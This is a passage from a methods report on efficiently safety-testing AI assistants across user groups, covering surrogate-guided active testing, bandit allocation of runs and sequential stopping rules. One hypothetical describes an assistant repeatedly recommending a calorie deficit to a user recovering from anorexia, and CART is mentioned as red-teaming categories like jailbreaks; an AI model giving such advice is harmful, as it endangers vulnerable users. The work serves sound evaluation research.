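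One experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier trained without any sevens. When the surrogate was retrained regularly, its average had a lower error than LURE, whose error sometimes jumped when the tester drew an ambiguous or mislabelled image. Without retraining, both methods did poorly. The new estimator gives up LURE's guarantee of unbiasedness, because any error in the surrogate directly affects the result. In another experiment, a surrogate trained once outperformed LURE without using any of the 50 test labels. But a safety tester could hardly report its estimate as a measured failure rate, because the estimate would be the same if every run had failed.

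Retraining a surrogate after every run takes a lot of computation with language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) therefore put a few labelled examples, usually 50, into the surrogate's prompt and left it unchanged after that. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on four text classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the four classification tasks with Llama 2, LURE lowered the median estimation error by 32% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters often worked for a target with 70 billion. Averaging the surrogate's predictions was mostly worse than LURE here, as expected when the surrogate no longer learns from the results.

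Berrada and colleagues also removed the need to run the tested model on every case in the pool before selection. Earlier methods required this because they assumed that the model's answers were cheap and only the correct labels were expensive, but a safety tester is trying to limit those runs. When the surrogate replaced the tested model during selection, a 7-billion-parameter surrogate still chose useful cases for the 70-billion-parameter target. This version scores each case by the surrogate's own uncertainty about the answer.

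In these experiments, the larger surrogate produced more than three times the error of random selection on a dataset of film reviews after 400 labels. The cause was mislabelled reviews. They were easy for both models, so they had low selection probabilities, and when one was selected, its apparent error received a large weight. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% had wrong labels. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem, but a tester can't do this before labelling the pool. In a safety test, a harmless conversation that the grader wrongly marks as a failure would have the same effect.

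Weak surrogates caused less severe problems. On MMLU, the smaller Llama model answered only 42% of questions correctly, and using it as a surrogate to test the larger one raised the error by 30% at 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues describe such results as comparable to random selection, which somewhat understates the increase in error.

A tester normally runs active testing only once and has no true value to compare the result with. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single test by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. Once a test had at least 100 labels, their 95% intervals for the error contained the true error about 94% of the time in most configurations. However, resampling can't account for a rare failure with a large weight that the tester has not yet drawn, and safety testers have most reason to worry about such failures.

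### Generated answers and the trouble with weights

Berrada and colleagues had the models answer with a single label. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let models write full answers and extracted the final choice. They first kept LURE and scored each question by the surrogate's average uncertainty about the next token, or piece of text. On four benchmarks, this did not beat uniform sampling.

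Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the score was poor. A model that can phrase the same answer in many ways scores as uncertain even when its answers agree in content. Modern models are also overconfident, so most scores fall in a narrow range near zero. They then switched to *semantic entropy*, which groups the surrogate's answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups, but LURE still failed to beat uniform sampling. They conclude that the weights are the main problem. When the surrogate is confident on a question that is hard for the tested model, the question has a low selection probability and a large weight, as with the misleading surrogate in the four-case pool.

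Their replacement returns to strata. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size, ordered by semantic entropy. For Neyman allocation, Liu and colleagues replace the unknown standard deviation in each stratum with a figure from the surrogate. If *p*ₕ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and *N*ₕ is the number of questions in the stratum, the number of labels is proportional to

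*N*ₕ × (√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) + 0.75)

The tester draws questions at random within each stratum and uses the stratified estimator from the previous section, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the surrogate is.

The constant 0.75 limits how far the rule departs from proportional allocation. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the tester samples the most uncertain stratum at most 1.67 times as densely as the most certain one. If the surrogate's scores were meaningless and all strata were equally variable, the variance would be at most 7% higher than under proportional allocation, apart from rounding.

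With 70 labels, the method lowered the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. The table lists how many labels each approach needed to reach the same precision.

**Labels needed for equal precision in the tests by Liu and colleagues**

| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Uniform sampling | Strata from the surrogate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
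| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5, 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen 3 VL, 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |
| Average | | | | 22.9% |

In a separate comparison on MMLU-Redux, the strata and the allocation contributed about equally to the gain. Proportional allocation over the same strata had 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling, the full method had 83.7%, and true Neyman allocation, the theoretical optimum, had 82.8%. At one budget, the full method appeared to beat this optimum by five points, presumably because of simulation noise, so differences of a few points between the variants mean little.

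LURE may still work outside classification. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions on medicine and science into statements that a model judges true or false. With the best acquisition function, LURE had about 40% less error than random selection. But only two of the nine acquisition functions they tried beat random selection on average over the three datasets, and scoring questions by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error. The researchers could identify the two good functions because they had the correct answer to every question, but a tester with an unlabelled pool would have had to guess which function to use.

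### What would have to hold for user profiles

The language-model tests above measured how well models classify texts or answer questions with known answers, mostly on knowledge benchmarks. None of them involved predicting which users would receive an unsafe reply. Applying the method to user profiles requires several things that these results do not establish.

The most doubtful assumption is that uncertainty indicates failures. A surrogate that gives ten different answers to a knowledge question is probably facing a hard question. But an assistant can recommend the same calorie deficit ten times out of ten to a user recovering from anorexia. Its semantic entropy would be close to zero, so the case would fall in the stratum that the tester samples least. A safety surrogate should instead predict the grader's verdict directly from the profile and the scenario. Liu and colleagues limited their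 experiments to answers that a program can reduce to a definite choice, which excludes most conversations about someone's health or money.

Some evidence suggests that safety failures can be predicted from text. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examined prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench that had produced no failure in five responses. For a Qwen model, 790 of 4,923 such prompts failed at least once when sampling continued to 150 responses. A classifier that used only the prompts' text, and had not seen the prompts it was ranking, helped predict which ones would fail later. Its scores were not calibrated probabilities, but LURE and stratification don't need them to be in order to remain unbiased. User profiles may carry similar information. The persona studies suggest that they do between broad groups, but a surrogate would have to find it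 within those groups.

Failures also have to be concentrated for a surrogate to save many runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models fail in systematic patterns, and that sampling failure-prone inputs more heavily saves more runs when failures are more concentrated. In the running example, suppose a surrogate flags a tenth of the pool, and the tester treats flagged and unflagged cases as two strata with Neyman allocation. By a rough calculation, matching the precision of 1,000 random runs takes about 470 runs if the flagged tenth contains 80% of all failures, and about 930 if it contains 30%.

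The surrogate must cost less to run than it saves in testing. On MMLU-Pro, Liu and colleagues saved 74 labels, but the surrogate had to generate ten answers to each of 12,032 questions, or about 120,000 answers. This is worthwhile if a label requires an expert and an answer from a small model costs almost nothing. A surrogate that had to hold ten 20-turn conversations for every pair of profile and scenario would probably cost more than it saved. One that reads the profile and scenario once and returns a score could save more than it costs even if the gain is modest, provided that the tester has enough graded conversations, from this system or a similar one, to check that its scores track real failures.

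## How can runs be steered towards the users for whom the system fails?

A surrogate must be trained on graded conversations before it can guide a test. A tester who has none can instead treat each stratum as an arm of a bandit and use the failures found so far to choose where to test next. The right algorithm depends on whether the tester wants to find as many failures as possible, identify the worst stratum, or list every stratum whose failure rate is above a limit.

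### Finding the most failures

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's failure rate. The usual choice for pass-or-fail results is the Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as they grow. The procedure is as follows:

1. The tester gives every stratum a Beta(1, 1) distribution, under which all failure rates are equally likely.
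2. The algorithm draws one random rate from each stratum's distribution.
3. The next run goes to the stratum with the highest draw, using a new user profile and request from that stratum.
4. The tester adds 1 to that stratum's *a* if the run failed, or to its *b* if it passed.
5. The tester returns to step 2 until the budget is spent.

A stratum with few runs has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets another run. As results come in, its distribution narrows around the true rate, and high draws become rare unless that rate is high.

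Suppose the tester in the running example has made ten runs in each stratum and got the most likely result. The table shows the chance that each stratum gets the next run. The last column is for a different rule, explained below.

**Invented example: choosing the next run after ten runs in each stratum**

| Stratum | Failures so far | Distribution of the failure rate | Chance of the next run under Thompson sampling | Upper-confidence-bound score |
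|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Beta(1, 11) | 2.9% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | Beta(1, 11) | 2.9% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0 | Beta(1, 11) | 2.9% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | Beta(2, 10) | 13.5% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 3 | Beta(4, 8) | 77.8% | 0.74 |

An unlucky start does less damage than it did to the tester who committed 950 runs to the wrong stratum. If the fourth stratum had shown three failures and the fifth only two, the fifth would still have the higher draw 32% of the time. It would therefore keep getting runs, and its higher failure rate would soon become clear.

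In a long test of *n* runs, a stratum with failure rate *p* gets about ln(*n*)/*d* runs. Here *d* is the relative entropy, *p* ln(*p*/*p**) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p**)), where *p** is the highest failure rate of any stratum. It is small when the two rates are hard to tell apart. In the example, the first four strata would get about 22, 25, 34 and 59 runs, and the tester would find about 266 failures, compared with 96 for equal shares and 300 for sending every run to the fifth stratum. The formula holds in the limit of very long tests, so it is only a guide for 1,000 runs.

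*Upper-confidence-bound* rules replace the random draws with a bonus for uncertainty. A common version gives each stratum the score p̂ₕ + √(ln *t*/(2*n*ₕ)), where *t* is the total number of runs so far, and picks the stratum with the highest score. After the results in the table, it picks the fifth stratum. If the system keeps failing there 30% of the time, the fifth stratum's score drops below the fourth's after about 20 more runs, and the rule switches to the fourth. If all observed rates matched the true ones, the fifth stratum would get about 858 of the 1,000 runs and the tester would find about 265 failures, almost the same as with Thompson sampling. The main practical difference is that Thompson sampling chooses at random, so the tester can record the selection probabilities and use them afterwards to correct the distorted failure rates.

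### Severity, parallel runs and grading errors

Some failures do more harm than others, so the tester can fix a severity score for each stratum before testing and multiply each draw by it. The choice of scores can matter more than the choice of algorithm, because it can change which stratum gets most of the runs. If a failure in the fourth stratum counted four times as much as one in the fifth, a run in the fourth would be worth 4 × 10%, or 0.40, against 0.30 in the fifth, and most runs would move to the fourth. If the tester used the population weights as scores, most runs would eventually go to the first stratum, because 0.70 × 1% is the largest of the five products.

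Long conversations take time, so a tester may want to launch many at once. With Thompson sampling, the tester makes a new set of draws for each run in the batch. Given the results in the table, a batch of 50 would contain about 39 runs in the fifth stratum, seven in the fourth and four in the other three together. The upper-confidence-bound rule would send all 50 to the fifth stratum, unless the tester included runs still in progress in *n*ₕ.

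Both rules rely on the grader's verdicts, even when those are wrong. If the grader marked a quarter of the safe conversations in the fourth stratum as failures, the apparent failure rate there would be 10% + 25% × 90%, or 32.5%. That is above the fifth stratum's 30%, so the algorithm would come to spend most of the budget on the fourth stratum, where most of the apparent failures are false alarms. When runs suddenly concentrate in one stratum, the tester should have a person read some of the failures that caused the shift before trusting it.

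### Finding the worst stratum

A developer may only need to know which group fares worst, for example to decide whom to protect first. In *fixed-budget best-arm identification*, the tester names one group at the end, and only the probability of naming the wrong one matters. The "best" arm here is the group with the highest failure rate. Finding failures has no value in itself, so the tester can use many runs on the group with the second-highest rate.

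A standard method is *sequential halving*, from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It divides the budget equally into stages, tests all remaining strata equally often in each stage, and then drops the half with the lowest observed failure rates. Five strata require three stages of 333 runs in the running example:

1. Each stratum gets about 67 runs, and the tester drops two.
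2. The remaining three get 111 runs each, and the tester drops one.
3. The last two get about 166 runs each, and the tester names the one that failed more often.

If the strata drop out in the order of their true rates, the fourth and fifth get about 344 runs each. By a normal approximation, the chance of naming the fourth instead of the fifth in the last stage is about one in a million.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, give the error bound for *K* strata as

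3 log₂*K* × exp(−*n*/(8*H* log₂*K*))

*H* is the largest value of *i*/Δᵢ², where Δᵢ is the gap between the highest failure rate and the *i*-th highest. In the example, *H* is about 59 and the bound is 2.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed one. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 5,450 runs, although by a rough calculation 200 runs would already give the right answer more than nine times out of ten. A tester who has plausible failure rates in mind will learn more from simulating the method with those rates than from the bound.

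Within each stage, Lalitha and colleagues' own method gives more runs to noisier arms, using the same rule that Saha and colleagues used to allocate queries to a grader. If the variances are known, the new bound for the running example is about one in 20,000. But the proof assumes normally distributed outcomes, so this figure does not apply to passes and failures. In most of their experiments, on artificial problems and film ratings, the versions for known and unknown variances beat all earlier algorithms.

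*Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) reports that, in numerical comparisons, rules that drop arms in phases perform better than upper-confidence-bound rules.

### Early evidence from classifiers

Treating groups of inputs as arms predates safety tests of language models. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to image and text classifiers. The groups were usually the model's predicted classes, such as all the images it labelled "lizard". Each group had a Beta distribution for the model's accuracy on it, and Thompson sampling chose the group from which the researchers would label the next example.

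The table shows how much of the test set had to be labeled to identify the least accurate class. The middle column uses random sampling but starts each Beta distribution from the model's own confidence instead of from no information. The Thompson sampling column starts the same way.

**Share of the test set needed to find the least accurate class, from Ji and colleagues**

| Dataset | Classes | Random sampling | Random sampling, informed start | Thompson sampling, informed start |
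|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 1,000 | 96.9% | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 20 | 53.9% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| DBpedia (text) | 14 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| SVHN (images) | 10 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 82.8% |

The informed start made almost no difference, so the savings came from choosing where to sample, and they were largest when there were many classes. On DBpedia, Thompson sampling needed more labels than random sampling to find the single worst class, but fewer to find the worst three (57% of the test set, against 92%). The DBpedia classifier was right about 99% of the time, which makes it the closest of the five to a mostly safe assistant. Even the successful cases took many labels. CIFAR-100 took about 2,500, a quarter of its test set.

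Ji and colleagues also weighted some mistakes ten times as heavily as others, and the advantage in finding the classes with the highest weighted error remained. To find several bad groups at once, they labelled one example from each of the *m* groups with the most extreme draws, another way to form a batch. They found Thompson sampling more reliably efficient than upper-confidence-bound rules. But it usually added little to the informed start when the goal was to estimate the accuracy of every class.

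### When there are more groups than runs

All of these methods need at least a few runs per stratum. If the tester describes users by five attributes with four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 strata, which is more than the 1,000 runs in the budget.

*Bayesian optimisation* chooses which groups to test by assuming that similar groups have similar failure rates. In *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, Ha (2022) first measures a few subgroups and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts a value for every untested subgroup and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method next measures the subgroup with the greatest *expected improvement*, meaning the amount by which it is expected to be worse than the worst one found so far. It then refits the model and repeats the process.

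Ha tested the method on predictions of income and bicycle rentals. In the income data, with subgroups formed from age, race, gender and relationship, the method found the worst subgroup after about 100 evaluations. In the bicycle data, it took 50 to 70. Random and exhaustive search took much longer on both datasets.

Each evaluation in these experiments measures performance on a whole subgroup, which would take many runs in a safety test. At 20 runs per subgroup, 100 evaluations would require 2,000 runs, and 20 runs give little information about a group that fails 2% of the time. A tester could do fewer runs per group and use the model to smooth out the noise, but that would rely more heavily on the assumption that similar groups behave alike.

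### Listing every stratum above a limit

A regulator with a limit of 8% needs to know which strata exceed it, not which stratum is worst. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares finding the best arms (here, strata) to a contest and finding all arms above a limit to an exam. In the paper's version of the problem, the tester has a fixed budget and fails if they put even one arm on the wrong side of the limit.

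Their rule, APT, runs each stratum once. After that, each run goes to the stratum with the smallest value of

√*n*ₕ × (|p̂ₕ − *L*| + ε)

where *L* is the limit and ε is a tolerance, so that mistakes about strata within ε of the limit do not count. At the end, the tester lists every stratum whose observed failure rate is at or above the limit.

With ε = 0 and the same ten results per stratum as before, the first three strata score 0.25, the fourth 0.06 and the fifth 0.70. The next run goes to the fourth stratum because it has the lowest score. The fifth has the lowest priority, even though its failure rate is the highest.

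This happens because the chance of putting a stratum on the wrong side of the limit shrinks roughly exponentially with *n*ₕΔₕ², where Δₕ is now the distance between its true rate and the limit. To keep the chance of any mistake small, the tester should make *n*ₕΔₕ² about equal across strata. A stratum half as far from the limit needs four times as many runs. The fifth stratum is 22 points from the limit and the fourth is two points away, so the fourth gets 121 times as many runs as the fifth.

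The next table compares three of the rules, calculated as if the observed failure rates matched the true ones.

**Invented example: where three rules send 1,000 runs**

| Rule and aim | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Stratum 3 | Stratum 4 | Stratum 5 | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound: most failures | 28 | 29 | 35 | 50 | 858 | 265 |
| Sequential halving: worst stratum | 67 | 67 | 178 | 344 | 344 | 149 |
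| APT: all strata above 8% | 50 | 67 | 270 | 608 | 5 | 78 |

Five runs is a small sample for the most dangerous stratum, but APT would keep testing it if all five happened to pass. Its score would then be only 0.18, well below the 0.49 that the others reach by the end. The first section's rough rule gave the fourth stratum even more runs, 777, because it also allowed for the larger variance of strata that fail more often, whereas APT treats all strata as equally noisy.

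Even with 608 runs, the fourth stratum's measured rate has about a 5% chance of falling below the limit by luck. If its true rate were 8.1%, no test of this size could settle which side of the limit it was on, yet APT would still use much of the budget on it. With a tolerance of two points, the fourth stratum's share falls to 473 runs and the fifth gets 13. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of misplaced arms, so a stratum too close to the limit to classify counts as one mistake and does not make the whole result a failure.

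APT has two advantages for a regulator. It can apply a different limit to each stratum, such as a stricter one for people in crisis, and the tester can stop at any time without fixing the budget beforehand. Locatelli and colleagues prove that, once the budget is large enough, no algorithm can beat APT by more than constant factors in the exponent. As with sequential halving, APT's guarantee is of little practical use here, because with ε = 0 it would take about 760,000 runs to bring the bound for the running example down to 5%.

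### Confirming strata one at a time

When the first confirmed problem already calls for action, waiting until the end to list the strata can delay that action. Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, avoid this delay by reporting each arm as soon as the evidence suffices. They were thinking of cases like drug trials, where patients are few and finding one dose that works matters more than classifying every dose.

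Their algorithm, HDoC, uses the upper-confidence-bound score given above to pick the next stratum. It lists a stratum as above the limit once p̂ₕ − √(ln(4*Kn*ₕ²/δ)/(2*n*ₕ)) reaches the limit, where δ is the accepted error probability. It removes a stratum as below the limit once the same expression, with a plus sign in place of the minus, falls below the limit. HDoC works to a set error rate instead of a fixed budget, so the number of runs depends on the results.

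HDoC starts with the worst strata, since they are the quickest to confirm. With δ = 5%, it would list the fifth stratum after about 168 runs there, or roughly 250 in total. It then stops testing that stratum and shifts runs towards the strata near the limit. Confirming the fourth would take about 33,500 runs. Bounds better suited to rare failures could cut that to about a third, which is still far more than a budget of 1,000 runs. A tester with that budget would get an early warning about the fifth stratum but no decision on the fourth.

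Kano and colleagues tested HDoC on artificial problems and on data from rheumatoid arthritis trials. They found that it outperformed versions of APT and of a best-arm algorithm that they had adapted to the same task.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a closely related problem by using a Bayesian method to estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some limit. Each prompt is an arm with a Beta distribution, and the next run goes to the prompt expected to most reduce the uncertainty about this number.

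In the running example, the Beta distributions give the fifth stratum a 99% probability of exceeding the 8% limit, the fourth 78% and each of the first three 40%. Another run in the fifth would change almost nothing, so the next run would go to one of the first three. APT would choose the fourth instead, but neither rule chooses the fifth, which has the most failures.

Compared with running every prompt equally often, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two benchmarks for AI agents and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, it offered little advantage because the tested model refused nearly all of them.

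### A test on airline scenarios

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared several of these rules on recorded conversations with a language-model agent. The agent, GPT-4o, handled airline requests such as bookings, cancellations and baggage changes, and a second copy of GPT-4o played the customer. There were 70 scenarios, 50 from the public benchmark τ-bench and 20 new ones. Each had between six and 17 recorded runs, for a total of 824. A run failed if the agent's actions or the final state of the booking system did not match a reference solution. In 24 scenarios, no run failed.

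Each scenario had a severity score based on the task. Actions that the agent could not undo scored 5, changes involving payment or confirmation 4, other changes 3 and requests for information 1. The researchers replayed each rule 30 times on the recorded runs, shuffling the runs each time. All rules got the same shuffled orders, and no run came up twice in one replay.

The rules included uniform allocation, two greedy rules and two versions of Thompson sampling. In nine steps out of ten, one greedy rule picked the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, and the other picked the one with the highest failure rate multiplied by severity. In the remaining steps, both picked at random. One version of Thompson sampling used only severity and the results so far. The other also used context, meaning facts about the task known in advance, such as whether it involved a change of date. After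 each run, it refitted a logistic regression that predicted every scenario's failure rate from these facts. Each prediction then counted as much as two extra runs in that scenario's Beta distribution.

The table shows the severity-weighted failures each rule found, as a percentage of what an oracle would find. The oracle knows all outcomes beforehand and picks the most severe failures.

**Severity-weighted failures found, as a share of the oracle's, in the tests by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury**

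| Rule | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Greedy, failure rate only | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Greedy, failure rate times severity | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without context | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with context | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

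At 50 runs, Thompson sampling with context found 3.5 times as much as uniform allocation. It used 2.8% of its runs on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2% for uniform allocation. It also found about five times as much per dollar, counting only the cost of the simulated customer. At 700 runs, its advantage had shrunk to about a fifth, because any rule that uses up most of the recorded runs will find most of the failures.

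Most of the gain came from two simple steps. Steering runs by failure rate raised the result at 50 runs from 24.9% to 66.5%, and multiplying that rate by severity raised it to 82.1%. Context and random draws together added only four more percentage points.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used paired tests to separate the effects of these two ingredients. Context improved Thompson sampling by about 5% at 50 runs and 3% at 100, but made no detectable difference at larger budgets, when most scenarios had results of their own. Thompson sampling's advantage over the better greedy rule was largest at 300 runs, where it was about 9%. The greedy rule picks at random in a tenth of its steps throughout, whereas Thompson sampling explores less as its distributions narrow. Between 100 and 200 runs, they found no reliable difference between the two. A tester with a very small budget would therefore lose little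 by using the greedy rule, which is easier to program and explain.

Two features of the experiment favour the adaptive rules. First, failures were so common that even a few runs per scenario were informative. The reported figures imply that uniform allocation found about 22 failures in 50 runs. Second, the score counts every failure, even when the same scenario fails repeatedly for the same reason. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures need not mean more varied ones. Each recorded run could be used only once, so the rules could choose any one scenario at most 17 times. A live test has no such limit, so a bandit could keep repeating one known fault until the budget ran out.

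### From scenarios to users

No published study appears to have tested a bandit algorithm that chooses among user profiles in a safety evaluation. The closest precedent in which the arms are groups of people is the coronavirus testing of travellers at Greece's borders.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method for safety-testing language models, in which the arms are categories of risk such as jailbreaks or the loss of human oversight. It first covers all categories, then uses Thompson sampling to decide how far to pursue the weak ones. A second model writes each new test based on earlier results, and a third grades it. CART found more failures than a fixed set of prompts in every tested system with such a baseline. But because it also rewrote the prompts, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the categories.

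The algorithms apply to users without change, because they need only a list of arms and a verdict on each run. The context model also applies, with attributes such as age or state of mind in place of facts about the task. It could predict failure rates for combinations of attributes that the tester has not yet tried, which would help most when there are many strata and few runs. Each run in a stratum of users can also use a new person and request, which is an advantage over fixed scenarios. To avoid collecting near-copies of one failure, a tester could deliberately vary the language, format and setting of later tests, as CART does.

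The gain may well be smaller in other tests. In the running example, 50 runs split equally among the strata would produce about five failures, compared with 22 in the airline test, so the algorithm would learn more slowly. If all failure rates were ten times lower, the formula for Thompson sampling would assign about 750 runs to the fourth stratum and over 400 to the third, so 1,000 runs would be too few for the algorithm to settle on the fifth.

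Grading is also harder. A program can check whether an airline agent changed the right booking, but judging advice to someone in crisis takes a person or another model. Zhang and colleagues found that changing which model wrote the tests and which graded them steered the search towards different evidence. Graders agreed well on whether a test had failed but less well on how serious the failure was, which is a reason to be wary of graders' severity scores. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set their severity scores in advance, though they note that a badly chosen score could lead the algorithm to neglect the scenarios that matter.

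They also warn that a scenario with few runs and no failures is unexamined, not "verified safe". The same applies to groups of users. A stratum that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, after which a bandit will seldom return to it. The tester can guard against this by giving every stratum a minimum number of runs. A stratum with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass 60 runs in a row less than 5% of the time, so 60 passes without a failure make such a rate unlikely. In the running example, a minimum of 60 runs per stratum would lower the expected number of failures found from about 266 to about 239.

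## When may testing stop?

A minimum of 60 runs per stratum is fixed in advance. After that, a tester can save money by stopping as soon as the results are clear, because a plainly safe or plainly dangerous stratum should not need many more runs. But a *stopping rule* that depends on the results needs different statistics from a fixed plan.

### Looking too often

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true failure rate about one time in 20 if the tester calculates it once, after a number of runs chosen beforehand. It misses more often if the tester recalculates it after every run and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to stop on a result that looks good only by luck.

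Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. For normally distributed results and equally spaced looks, the chance of a false alarm in a 5% test rises to about 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. If the looks continue forever, a false alarm is certain eventually.

Hait found the same in a simulated comparison of two equally good systems. The simulated tester looked at a 95% interval after each batch of runs and declared one system better as soon as the whole interval was above zero. This happened in 16.38% of 10,000 tests, whereas it would happen in 2.5% with a single planned look.

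Repeated checking also raises the false alarm rate when failures are rare. Suppose the tester in the running example checks the first stratum, whose true failure rate is 1%, after every run and stops if an exact 95% interval lies entirely above 1%. By a rough calculation, this false alarm occurs in about 6% of tests within 100 runs and in about 13% within 1,000. With one planned check, it would occur in at most 2.5%.

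A tester who plans only a few looks at the data can use a stricter significance level at each. Pocock's 1977 method, for example, tests at about 1.6% at each of five equally spaced looks to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. But a bandit algorithm uses the results after every run, and nobody knows in advance how many runs a stratum will get, so a tester who uses one needs an error guarantee that holds after every run.

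### Wald's test on one stratum

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for factory quality control. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate, here 1%, and an unacceptable one, here 5%, then tracks how many times more probable the results are under 5% than under 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each pass by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

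If the tester accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, Wald's limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and its inverse, 1/19. The tester rejects the stratum if the ratio is 19 or more and passes it if the ratio is 1/19 or less. Using the unrounded value of 0.96, 72 clean runs bring the ratio below 1/19. One failure postpones the pass to run 112, and two postpone it to run 152. Two failures in the first eight runs are enough for rejection.

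Testing continues as long as the number of failures differs from 2.5% of the runs made so far by no more than about 1.8.

A fixed plan with the same error rates needs 181 runs and rejects the stratum if five or more fail. By a rough calculation, Wald's test takes about 110 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. At 2.5%, it takes about 160 runs on average, sometimes far more than 181, and is almost equally likely to accept or reject the stratum. The error rates hold only for strata with failure rates at or below 1% or at or above 5%, so the tester should choose these two limits so that a wrong verdict on a stratum between them does little harm.

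### Evidence as winnings

*Testing by betting* interprets the same multiplication as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each failure multiplies the money by 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.96. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the tester loses money on average.

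In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most one in 20. Otherwise, a gambler who always quit at 20 would profit on average. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) presents this result, Ville's inequality, as the basis of the method. The tester may therefore check the results after every run, stop at any time for any reason, and reject the 1% limit whenever the money reaches 20 units. The chance of wrongly rejecting the limit is at most 5% over the whole test, however long it lasts.

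Two failures in the first seven runs are enough to stop testing, because 5 × 5 × 0.96⁵ is just over 20. A separate bet, against the claim that the failure rate is 5% or more, can show that the stratum is safe. Each pass multiplies the money by about 1.04 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2, so it reaches 20 after 73 runs without a failure. Wald's test needed one run fewer because its lower limit is slightly less strict.

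The tester can choose any bet that is fair under the claim, and can change it from run to run as long as each bet is fixed before its result is known. The choice affects the test's speed but not its validity. The bet above suits a true failure rate of 5%. If the true rate is 30%, betting on 30% gains evidence about 1.7 times as fast per run as the bet above. But betting on 30% would lose evidence in a stratum that fails 5% of the time, even though that stratum also exceeds the limit.

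### From bets to intervals

A tester can construct a *confidence sequence* by making such bets against every possible failure rate at once. After each run, the interval consists of the rates against which the tester has not yet won 20 units. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses this construction to measure a new model's accuracy.

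A tester with no particular alternative in mind can divide the starting unit evenly among bets on all failure rates from zero to one. With *x* failures in *n* runs, the result is a short formula. A candidate rate stays in the interval as long as it gives exactly *x* failures a probability above

1/(20(*n* + 1))

For five failures in 100 runs, the interval extends from 0.7% to 16.0%, compared with 1.6% to 11.3% for the exact interval for a single planned look. It is wider because it allows a look after every run. Spreading the bet also slows testing when the question is narrow. It takes 158 clean runs to exclude a failure rate of 5%, compared with 73 for the bet designed for that purpose.

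### Watching five strata

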